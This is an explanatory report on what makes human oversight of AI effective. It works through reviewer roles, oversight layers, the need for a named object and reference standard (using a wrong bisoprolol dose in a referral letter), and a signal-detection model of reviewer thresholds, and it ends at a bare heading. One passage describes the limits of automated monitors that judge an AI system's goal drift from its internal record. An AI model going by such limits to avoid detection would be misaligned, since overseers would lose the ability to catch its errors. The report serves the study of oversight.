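# What makes human oversight of AI an effective control: what reviewers check and against what standard

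## What human oversight of AI is and what it is for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is deliberate work by people who monitor an AI system and step in where needed to reduce the risk of harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting a patient's report that software drafted and a warehouse operator watching robots move stock, with the means to halt them. Both are reviewers, people who judge an AI system's output or action and can accept, change or stop it. Researchers have studied much the same job for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where people watch over automatic machinery. The European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

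This report follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) in defining human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

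One example is software that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The risks are missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Monitoring here means comparing the software's output with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. It can fail because the signs of an error never reach the radiologist, or because she overlooks them on a crowded screen or misreads them.

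The radiologist can intervene by overruling the software on one scan, flagging the case or passing it to a senior colleague, and the hospital can suspend the tool or have the vendor retrain it. Each of these interventions requires someone with the authority and skill to act while there is still time. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar from which the framework grew, also lists fitting intentions among the conditions for effectiveness, alongside control over the system and access to the relevant facts. A reviewer whose employer rewards speed may have all the control and information she needs and still approve everything without proper checks.

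The last part of the definition is the most demanding because it makes the number of interventions a poor measure of success. A reviewer who overrules the software forty times a week may be preventing forty errors or introducing them, and Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself add inaccuracy and bias. They describe three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next level, error detection, the reviewer has to notice that an output is wrong while the system carries on as normal. At the highest, synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone.

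### Approving an output and stopping a process

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define it by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the required approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch.

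One car can have both a gate and a switch. If it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, that control is a gate. If it also reroutes itself around traffic, and the driver can override the route but need not approve it, that control is a switch. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the driver has stopped paying attention, in which case the car never changes lanes but continues to reroute itself.

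A gate is safer in one respect, because nothing gets through by neglect, but it guarantees only that somebody acts. Suppose a clerk must sign every refusal letter that an AI system drafts, and signs each one without opening the file. No letter can go out without the signature, but a script that pressed "approve" would send the same letters to the same people, including any that were wrong. Approving outputs without checking them is called rubber-stamping.

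Baum and Laux conclude that requiring a person's approval does not by itself make that person an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor operations and to intervene to substantially reduce risks caused by AI. Under their definition, a person in the role of overseer is never a necessary step in the process.

That step is more debatable. A clerk who reads each letter against the file and refuses to sign the wrong ones is preventing harm, which is the criterion in Gaube and colleagues' definition. Baum and Laux can say that this clerk holds two roles, and they warn that the roles conflict, because someone who has to keep a process moving loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. The warning seems right under either vocabulary. Whether review lowers risk depends less on the label than on whether the reviewer decides differently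 when the output is wrong. "Reviewer" here covers people in both roles.

A switch for overriding an AI system gives a person no control when there is no time to use it. If a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the driver can't correct it in time, even if the manual says the driver is in charge. But the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a separate, anticipatory kind of involvement, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on how the system behaves.

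### Single outputs, the system over time, and compliance

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a reviewer checks individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people look at how the system performs across many cases and fix the system or the way an organisation uses it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight. A system designer who monitors a model for drift, a change in its effectiveness over time, and eventually retrains it is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders retraining in response to patient reports is doing compliance oversight.

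These jobs need different information. Suppose the software misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. Even a careful radiologist who reads a few dozen scans in a shift has almost no chance of seeing the pattern, because it shows up only across many more scans. An analyst with six months of results can see it, but too late to help the patients already sent home. Periodic review changes only future decisions, unless the organisation holds outputs back until the review is complete.

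Success in one layer of oversight is weak evidence of success in another. A hospital might have excellent monthly statistics even though its night shift approves everything, or it might have complete paperwork without good statistics or careful review. Adding overseers does not necessarily help either. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

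### What people want a reviewer for

The definition above gives reducing harm as the purpose of oversight, but lawmakers and organisations have also had other purposes in mind. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what role they want that person to play. They ask, "What do we want humans in a loop to do?" Without an answer, nobody can tell whether adding the person worked.

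"Humans in the Loop" distinguishes nine possible roles for a person overseeing an AI system. The most familiar is catching errors, which include outputs that are false and outputs that are sound in general but wrong for the case. In the paper's example of the second kind, software estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

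Preventing unfairness is similar, but it requires the reviewer to make a value judgment as well as know the facts, because an output can be statistically accurate, given the data behind it, and still reflect a bias that society rejects. Reviewers may be badly placed to make that judgment. AlgoSoc's *Designing a 'fair' human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a workshop on two real systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare, where participants noticed that developers had built the systems on the biased intuitions of the people assigned to check them. These were impressions from an afternoon's discussion of case studies rather than measurements, but it is plausible that a reviewer who shares a system's bias will see nothing to correct.

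Oversight also has purposes that have less to do with accuracy. One is to give reasons to the people affected. A person who has lost a job or been refused parole may want an explanation in order to accept the decision or contest it, and a human can often supply one where a complex model cannot. Another is to show respect. Some hold that deciding about someone by machine treats them as an object, and that they are owed a human decision-maker whether or not accuracy improves. A third is responsibility, since courts and the public can hold a named reviewer to account. This can be legitimate where the reviewer has the power, information and time to make the decision. Crootof and colleagues borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a reviewer who has none of these and is blamed for an outcome they could not have changed.

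In the remaining roles that Crootof and colleagues describe, a reviewer may be there to take over in a breakdown, slow a process down, connect the system to its users, or preserve a job. A reviewer may also be there only to show that somebody has done something about automation, which they suspect is true of many reviewers.

The following sections judge oversight mainly by how well it catches and corrects errors, including unfair outcomes, partly because errors can be counted and partly because several of the other purposes depend on this one. A reviewer who never examined the case can only rationalise the decision afterwards, and blaming a reviewer who could not have noticed the error is scapegoating. The claim that people are owed a human decision-maker for its own sake does not depend on catching errors, so evidence about error rates cannot settle it.

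### A control that exists and a control that works

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Control*, with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. An organisation can therefore list a sign-off procedure as a control even if the procedure has no effect.

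In computer security, the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, describes a *security control assessment* as finding out whether controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. The same three tests apply to the clerk with the refusal letters. The control is implemented if the office has appointed a clerk, trained her and given her a way to reject a letter. It operates as intended if she opens the files and compares them with the letters. It produces the desired outcome if fewer people are wrongly refused. An inspector can confirm the appointment from documents in an afternoon, but the outcome has to be measured, and the clerk is an *effective* control only if the measurements show a reduction in a named harm.

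Many writers ask for oversight to be "meaningful" as well as effective. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines the two words separately: meaningful oversight improves the quality of decisions instead of being a formality, and effective oversight has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) treats them as synonyms. Little seems to be lost by doing the same, because the EDPS definitions overlap heavily.

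Human review can be in place and still let many errors through, as happened in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not monitor, charged those who failed to respond, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers may well have prevented many false accusations, but the comparison does not prove it, since the cases that reached a person could have differed from the rest. The state later agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination, which these figures suggest would reduce the errors but leave many uncorrected.

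The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes some items that any organisation could satisfy on paper, such as documented roles, and others that test performance, such as the rate at which reviewers detect errors and their response to anomalies planted by testers. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risk.

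### Basic terms and kinds of evidence

A few terms recur in the research. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, the scan software marks a bleed that is not there and the doctor treats it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. For example, the software marks nothing and the doctor overlooks a real bleed. *Ground truth* is the answer researchers treat as correct when measuring a reviewer's or system's accuracy.

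A later diagnosis may provide the ground truth for one scan. But Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for whether an oversight arrangement as a whole is "safe enough", so somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether reviewers catch errors. A mathematical model separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the reviewer's readiness to object. Studies of consistency compare the verdicts of different people who apply the same standard to the same case. In experiments on automation bias, time pressure and possible improvements to review, researchers can plant the errors themselves and so know which outputs are wrong, but the setting may be unlike the participants' ordinary work. Records from public offices, hospitals, professional practice and software teams come from real decisions, but an entry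 showing that a caseworker accepted an AI recommendation usually doesn't show whether she should have.

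## Why a check needs both an object and a standard

Judging whether a reviewer was right to accept an AI output requires knowing what she was checking and what she was comparing it with. A rule can easily require a review without specifying either. For example, "A doctor must review every letter before it goes out" specifies who reviews the letter and when, but not what the doctor should establish.

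Suppose a family doctors' practice uses AI software to draft referral letters from medical records. One patient takes bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. Her cardiologist chose 1.25 mg a day, but somebody mistakenly typed 10 mg into her record. The software repeats the 10 mg in a draft letter to a hospital clinic. Both are ordinary doses, so the wrong one doesn't look odd.

Two doctors review the draft letter. The first compares it line by line with the record, finds every statement there, and approves the draft. The second compares the dose with the cardiologist's instructions and rejects the draft. Neither was careless, but they applied different standards. The first checked for faithfulness to the record, and the second checked for clinical correctness, which here is whether the letter gives the dose this patient should be taking.

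The two standards can also conflict in the opposite way. If the software had silently replaced 10 mg with 1.25 mg, the letter would have been clinically correct but unfaithful. The practice might still want to reject it, because software that changes doses without flagging the change may get the next dose wrong.

### The argument in steps

The general argument runs as follows.

1. To check something is to compare it with something else and respond to any difference.
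2. A comparison has two terms. In a review they are the object of review (the particular thing checked) and the reference standard (what the reviewer compares it with to decide whether it is acceptable).
3. If nobody has named one of these terms, careful reviewers can fill the gap differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same output without either being wrong.
4. To find out later whether the review worked, somebody has to count the wrong outputs that reviewers let through and the right ones they stopped. Nobody can sort outputs into wrong and right without an object and a standard.
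5. So if the object or the standard stays unnamed, nobody can show that the review is an effective control.

Naming both the object and the standard is necessary but not sufficient for an effective check. For example, a doctor with a clear standard can still be too tired to apply it.

Premise 4 needs some care. A hospital could let doctors review letters however they liked, and count overdoses before and after it introduced the review. If overdoses fell and nothing else had changed, that would be good evidence that the review helped, even though the hospital never gave the doctors a standard. But to count overdoses, the hospital would have to compare the doses patients took (the object) with the doses they should have taken (the standard). The argument therefore applies first to whoever evaluates the review. The reason to give the reviewers an object and a standard too is more practical.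 Without them, the hospital can't say which part of the reviewers' work helped, or what a new doctor should do.

### Changing the object

Now suppose the clinic's own software reads the letter and drafts a prescription, which a hospital doctor signs. If the prescription is the object of review, the family doctor's approval of the letter is very little evidence that the prescription is right. The software could select the wrong tablet even if the letter is right, or the letter could be wrong and the hospital doctor could notice the patient's slow pulse and prescribe the low dose anyway.

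The prescription also has several possible standards of its own. If it repeats the 10 mg, the verdicts are as follows.

| Object of review | Reference standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Medical record | Pass |
| Letter | Dose the cardiologist chose | Fail |
| Prescription | Letter | Pass |
| Prescription | Usual dose range for the drug | Pass |
| Prescription | Dose the cardiologist chose | Fail |

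A dose eight times too high passes three of the five checks. An organisation could therefore record three approvals and still give the patient the wrong dose.

When an AI system carries out a long series of actions, somebody also has to decide how many of them make up one object. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a simple way to calculate this. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all the earlier steps were correct. Then a stretch of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the organisation wants that figure to be no lower than some target *τ*, the longest stretch it can allow between checks is

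*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the answer is 13 steps, since 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49.

A task of 100 steps would then need eight checks. If each check repairs a faulty stretch 99 per cent of the time and never spoils a correct one, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most about 3.8 per cent. On the same assumptions, the risk with a single check at the end is just under 1 per cent. This lower risk assumes that a reviewer can repair a hundred steps as reliably as thirteen, and that no step did irreversible damage before she saw it. Li and colleagues therefore want a check before any irreversible action. These numbers are illustrations, and *p* would be hard to measure in practice.

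### Auditing, diagnosis and feedback control

Other fields that depend on checking have long required people to name both the object and the standard. Accountants who check something other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report, work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It uses the term "underlying subject matter" for what is measured or evaluated, and "criteria" for the benchmarks. Before taking on the work, accountants must establish that the subject matter is appropriate and the criteria are suitable. If either condition is not met and nobody can fix the problem, they must decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it.

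The IAASB's reason is close to premise 3. Without suitable criteria, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Its example is customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners get reasonably consistent results when using them in similar circumstances.

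Two of the more detailed rules would carry over well to AI review. Accountants can offer a cheaper service, called limited assurance, in which they do less checking, but criteria that are unsuitable for the full service are unsuitable for this one too. By the same logic, a practice that can spare only thirty seconds per letter can have the doctor check fewer things, but it still needs to tell her what she is checking for. The second rule lets an accountant report on a single aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though she may have to make the restriction clear. The first doctor could have done this by approving the letter with the note "matches the record; dose not confirmed".

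Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how accurate a test is. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should report. It calls the test being evaluated the index test, and the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition the reference standard. Researchers should describe both in enough detail for others to repeat the study, and justify their choice of reference standard if there were alternatives. The choice matters because a test's measured accuracy can change with the definition of the reference standard, even if the test stays the same.

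A reviewer is a kind of test too, since she sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. The first doctor got the bisoprolol letter right if the standard is faithfulness, but missed a dangerous error if it is clinical correctness. Any figure for her accuracy is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which standard it uses.

A reference standard doesn't have to be perfect, and Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for one that is free of error. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, defines "correct" in its experiment as agreement between the AI system and labels assigned by people. It acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong, so readers can allow for possible errors when they interpret the results.

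Feedback control, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, provides the simplest example. A car's cruise control measures the current speed, *y*, and compares it with the speed the driver has chosen, the set point *r*. The difference, *e* = *r* − *y*, is the error, and the device opens or closes the throttle to reduce it. If either the measured speed or the set point is missing, there is no error to reduce. Either can also be wrong while the mechanism works perfectly. A driver can set 130 km/h on a road with a limit of 80, or wheels of the wrong size can make the speed measurement inaccurate, so that the car steadily holds a speed the driver didn't choose.

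The analogy with engineering is limited because a set point is a number that a machine can compare with another number, whereas a person needs training to apply a standard like "clinically correct". Auditing is probably the closest of these fields to AI review, because its criteria guide a professional's judgment without replacing it.

### Why the standard must be independent of the output

Comparing the letter with the medical record would have exposed the 10 mg if the software had invented it. But the software copied the figure correctly from a faulty entry, so the letter and the record share the error, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The standard has to be independent of whatever might have caused the error the reviewer is looking for, including the output itself.

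Li and colleagues prove a version of this for automated monitors that read an AI system's internal record to judge whether the system has drifted from its goal. The same reasoning applies to the letter. Two patients could have identical records, and therefore identical letters, even though 10 mg is right for one and wrong for the other. A reviewer who sees only the letter and the record has the same information in both cases, so she must give the same verdict, and it will be wrong for one of the patients. Adding a second reviewer or a second AI system does not help if it reads only the same record.

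The result rules out certainty but still allows informed suspicion. A doctor who knows that frail patients seldom take 10 mg may well ring the pharmacy, but that knowledge also comes from outside the record.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry. It can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, but a reader can't tell whether the paper exists without looking it up. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly one biomedical paper in 277 in early 2026 listed a reference to a non-existent work. They also mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

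Even with a sound reference available, a reviewer can lose her independence by reading the output first. Suppose the doctor reads "10 mg" in the draft and then asks the patient, "You take ten milligrams, don't you?" The patient's "yes" is then partly a repetition of the letter. For the same reason, Bossuyt and colleagues want diagnostic studies to report whether the people who applied the reference standard already knew the result of the index test. IAASB's standard likewise lists self-review, where accountants assess their own work, among the threats to proper conduct. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, addresses the problem by having people establish the answer independently and store a verified copy before they introduce a deliberate error for the AI system to find.

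In some jobs that order isn't possible. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside an AI system from people who think *through* it. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and considers the software's marks belongs to the first group. Their example of the second is a surgeon who operates with a digital overlay showing the structures beneath the tissue. She can't easily use her view of the anatomy to check the overlay, because the overlay is part of that view. Someone else would have to check it, or she would have to do so at another time against a separate scan.

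### Facts, inferences and opinions

Someone who reads a thermometer knows in advance that the number is a temperature. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that a person reviewing text from a general-purpose AI model doesn't know in advance what kind of statement she will read. She must therefore decide what each passage is before she can choose the standard to check it against. Naito proposes checking factual reports for truth, inferences for plausibility, opinions for justification, calculations for correctness and narratives for coherence.

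The referral letter might contain these three sentences: "She takes bisoprolol 10 mg daily. Her breathlessness is probably due to heart failure. She should be seen within two weeks." The doctor can't check all three against a single source. She can look up the first, but the second requires her to weigh the symptoms and test results, and the third requires her to ask whether the reasons given justify the urgency.

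Reviewers can easily make mistakes at this step. Suppose an earlier doctor wrote "?heart failure" in the record, with the question mark indicating a suspicion, and the AI's draft letter says "known heart failure". A reviewer who treats this as a fact to look up will find "heart failure" in the record and move on. She would have caught the change if she had asked whether the letter was reporting a diagnosis or a suspicion.

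Naito also notes that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by omission. Even "faithful to the record" therefore covers two standards. Everything in the letter must appear in the record, and the letter must include everything in the record that the clinic needs, such as an allergy. Naito quotes figures for AI-written clinical summaries of 1.47 per cent for invented content and 3.45 per cent for omissions, so a reviewer who applied only the first standard would miss the more common kind of error.

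Naito expects the work of classifying passages to remain even as AI models become more accurate, since a general-purpose model can always produce any kind of statement. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how much effort the work takes, and Naito presents the growth of this work as a hypothesis. Software could do some of it by labelling each sentence as copied, inferred or suggested, but reviewers would then have to check the labels, at least occasionally.

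### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* approaches the subject from the side of the person. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did.
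- **Self-control.** She can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their view, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible. They sum up the account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so calling a reviewer effective means she is effective enough for her setting.

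The four conditions explain failures that the object-and-standard argument can't. A doctor who sees letters only after they have gone out lacks causal power, even if her standard is clear. A doctor whose only aim is to clear the pile by six o'clock lacks fitting intentions. The object-and-standard argument therefore can't replace the four conditions, but whether they could replace it depends on whether epistemic access already includes a standard.

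There is a decent case that a reviewer needs a standard. Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer may need to know which effects of an intervention are "most desirable", and that this can require knowledge of social norms as well as facts. For example, a doctor can't know that correcting a dose is better than leaving it alone without some basis for ranking the two.

But both doctors in the example have such a basis. The first thinks the letter is meant to pass on the record accurately, so she ranks faithful copying highest. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she lacks epistemic access because she doesn't know about the danger to the patient. But this answer works only if the review is meant to prevent overdoses. If it is meant to stop the software from distorting records, she knows everything she needs to. Their definition allows for this because it requires only that the reviewer know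 enough to achieve her relevant objectives. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague so that the definition fits many settings.

The definition of epistemic access therefore requires the reviewer to have a standard without specifying which one. That is reasonable for a general definition, but an employer who wants letters checked still has to choose a standard.

Sterz and colleagues also criticize the EU's AI Act because its list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting the system's output but doesn't mention its input. This criticism fits the letter well, since the mistake in the bisoprolol case was in the input.

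### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, sort safeguards mainly by when they act. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, which is a narrower sense than the one in ISO 31000. They use "oversight" for review after the event, and also for policy and governance. A rule that blocks any bisoprolol dose above 10 mg would be control in their sense, and a monthly audit of old letters would be oversight. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control. For example, a doctor who spots a wrong dose also needs a way to hold the letter back.

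A standard can be set before a check or during it. According to Manheim and Homewood, control needs either limits defined beforehand or a person's immediate judgment about what to allow. Predefined limits are consistent and easy to test, but the rule in the example does not catch the wrong dose of 10 mg. A doctor's judgment on the spot could catch it, though another doctor might judge differently.

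They consider the ability to detect failures essential to every form of oversight. They define a failure as a violation of governance or ethical standards, or harm in the real world. Under that definition, a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant standard can't recognise a violation of it, and can detect a failure only once harm occurs.

Manheim and Homewood also show that managers partly decide where the boundaries of the object lie. They describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects defective goods. Managers can treat the line and the inspection as two separate parts or as one system. If they separate them, they will naturally measure how many defects the line produces and how many of those the inspector catches, whereas if they combine them, they will naturally measure only the defects that leave the factory. Similarly, letter-drafting software that gets one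 dose in twenty wrong might look alarming when assessed on its own, but safe when assessed together with the doctors, for as long as they remain vigilant.

Manheim and Homewood offer a template for documenting each safeguard. It has entries for timing, the risks addressed, the human involvement, the conditions under which the method works, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it, but none for what the reviewer compares the output with. The entry for risks doesn't quite cover this, because both doctors could truthfully write "errors in referral letters" there.

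### Can experts do without stated criteria?

An experienced doctor might glance at the letter and sense that the dose is wrong before she can say why. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when someone overseeing a factory robot sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. If good reviewers work like this, writing down a standard for them seems unnecessary.

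The robot case is persuasive because everybody already agrees that a robot must not injure a worker. Under the object-and-standard argument, there must be a standard and the people who evaluate the review must know what it is, but reviewers don't have to recite it or apply it consciously. Anyone who claims that experts judge well is also relying on a standard, because the claim means that the experts' verdicts match something, perhaps the patient's later progress or another specialist's view.

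Expert judgment can serve as the reference standard without being reduced to a formula. For example, a practice could define the correct dose as the one that two cardiologists would choose after examining the patient separately. The IAASB also leaves room for professional judgment, although it does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

The objection is strongest where a single expert does all the reviewing and everyone shares her idea of what counts as wrong, because writing the standard down would add little. It is much weaker in a practice with twelve doctors, some of whom think the job is proofreading. Even there, a written standard may not fully solve the problem, since there is evidence that people's standards shift while they review.

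### Failures that nobody foresaw

The opposite worry is that reviewers will follow a written standard so closely that they miss problems it doesn't list. Suppose the practice tells its doctors to check the name, the doses, the allergies and the diagnosis. A letter passes on every item, but it includes the patient's new address, and the clinic will send a copy to the former partner she is hiding from because the record still names him as her contact. A doctor who works down the list may approve the letter, whereas a doctor with no list might have considered who would read it.

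Manheim and Homewood recognise this kind of weakness. They note that safeguards can fail when technical limits are incompletely specified, or when reviews before deployment concentrate on failures that are easy to test.

Calling the letter a failure already appeals to the standard that a letter must not put the patient in danger. The list was a poor summary of that standard. Knowing this doesn't help the practice much, because any list it writes will leave something out.

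The IAASB faced the same difficulty, and its solution is more useful. It states in its standard that circumstances vary too widely to anticipate them all, so it gives accountants objectives as well as requirements and makes them responsible for any further procedures the objectives call for. In exceptional cases, they may replace a required procedure that would not achieve its aim with one that would. The practice could likewise give doctors both the list and its purpose. A doctor could then stop a letter for a reason not on the list, provided she wrote the reason down.

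The drawback is that "must not put the patient in danger" is broad enough for two careful doctors to disagree about, which is the problem that naming a standard was meant to solve. The practice could limit this problem by having a second doctor decide these cases and by adding to the list any reason that keeps coming up. How much a list narrows reviewers' attention is better answered by trials of checklists than by argument.

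## A mathematical model of the reviewer

A doctor who knows which standard to apply to a referral letter still has to decide how suspicious she must be before she stops it. If she stops very few letters, she may be bad at spotting errors, or she may spot them but be reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 1950s to describe how people decide, from noisy evidence, whether a signal such as a faint tone is present.

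In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study human oversight. They argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Two quantities describe a reviewer. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of ill patients a test detects.) Her threshold, *c*, is how much evidence of error she needs before she flags an output.

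The distinction between sensitivity and threshold matters in practice because some remedies change one and not the other. Access to the cardiologist's notes could raise the doctor's sensitivity. Telling her to send back anything doubtful only lowers her threshold, so she will catch more wrong letters but also stop more right ones.

### The model

Suppose reading a letter leaves the doctor with some level of suspicion, *x*. Wrong letters make her more suspicious on average, but an unusual dose may be intended and a wrong dose may look ordinary. The simplest version of the model assumes that *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. Its mean is −*d*′/2 for right letters and +*d*′/2 for wrong ones, so *d*′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At *d*′ = 0, she can't tell right letters from wrong ones.

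She flags a letter when *x* is greater than *c*, so the probabilities are

P(flag a wrong letter) = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

P(flag a right letter) = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. Raising *c* lowers both probabilities and lowering it raises both. To catch more wrong letters without stopping more right ones, she needs a higher *d*′.

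Researchers can also estimate *d*′ and *c* from a reviewer's record. If she flags a share *H* of the wrong outputs and a share *F* of the right ones, then *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* is the inverse of Φ. These formulas fail for someone who catches every error, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, used a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. A reviewer who caught all of ten planted errors would then have a hit rate of 95 per cent.

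### A thousand referral letters

Suppose the doctor reviews 1,000 letters, 50 of them wrong, and her *d*′ is 1.5. If she sets *c* = 0, midway between the two means, she catches 77 per cent of the wrong letters, or about 39. She also flags 23 per cent of the 950 correct ones, or about 215.

She makes 227 mistakes in all, counting the 11 wrong letters she misses. If she had approved the whole pile unread, she would have made only 50, and her accuracy would have been 95 per cent instead of the 77 per cent she achieves by reviewing carefully.

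Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. To find the best threshold, she has to weigh their costs. Under the model, a suspicion level of *x* is e^(*d*′*x*) times as likely to come from a wrong letter as from a right one. If *p* is the base rate, she should flag the letter when

*p* × (cost of a miss) × e^(*d*′*x*) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false flag).

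Solving for *x* gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost:

*c* = ln(*β*)/*d*′, where *β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss).

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the same three quantities: the base rate, the sensitivity, and the ratio of costs and benefits.

With 50 wrong letters in 1,000, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 19. A doctor who counts both mistakes equally should therefore set *c* at ln(19)/1.5, or about 1.96. She then catches about 6 wrong letters and flags about 3 correct ones. She lets 44 wrong letters through even though she has read every letter and minimised her total mistakes.

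The threshold *c* = 0 is right only if *β* = 1, which means a miss must be 19 times as bad as a false flag. The table below gives the results for several thresholds, with the harm from one false flag as the unit.

| Threshold | Wrong letters caught | Right letters flagged | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| 1.96 | 6 | 3 | 48 | 846 |
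| 1.00 | 20 | 38 | 68 | 607 |
| 0 | 39 | 215 | 227 | 431 |
| −1.11 | 48 | 608 | 609 | 638 |

The lowest threshold in the table is best if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag. At that threshold, the doctor would query almost two-thirds of the correct letters, which few practices would tolerate for long.

Two doctors with the same ability and the same idea of a wrong letter could therefore catch 39 errors and 6 errors respectively, and both could defend their work. To choose between them, the practice has to include the costs in its standard. It doesn't need to mention *β*. The rule is equivalent to flagging a letter when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

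(cost of a false flag) / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as querying a correct letter, the practice can tell its doctors to query any letter they think has more than a one in twenty chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, doctors should query only letters that are more likely wrong than right. How bad a miss is also depends on the error. A ten-minute call to the pharmacy is worthwhile to prevent a dangerous dose, but not to correct a misspelt street name.

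Better software also raises the best threshold. If only 5 letters in 1,000 are wrong and a miss is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from 0 to about 1.57, and the doctor catches only about one error in five. A lower catch rate after an upgrade may therefore be a sensible response to rarer errors rather than carelessness, although people may also miss rare errors for other reasons.

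### Accuracy can hide a change of threshold

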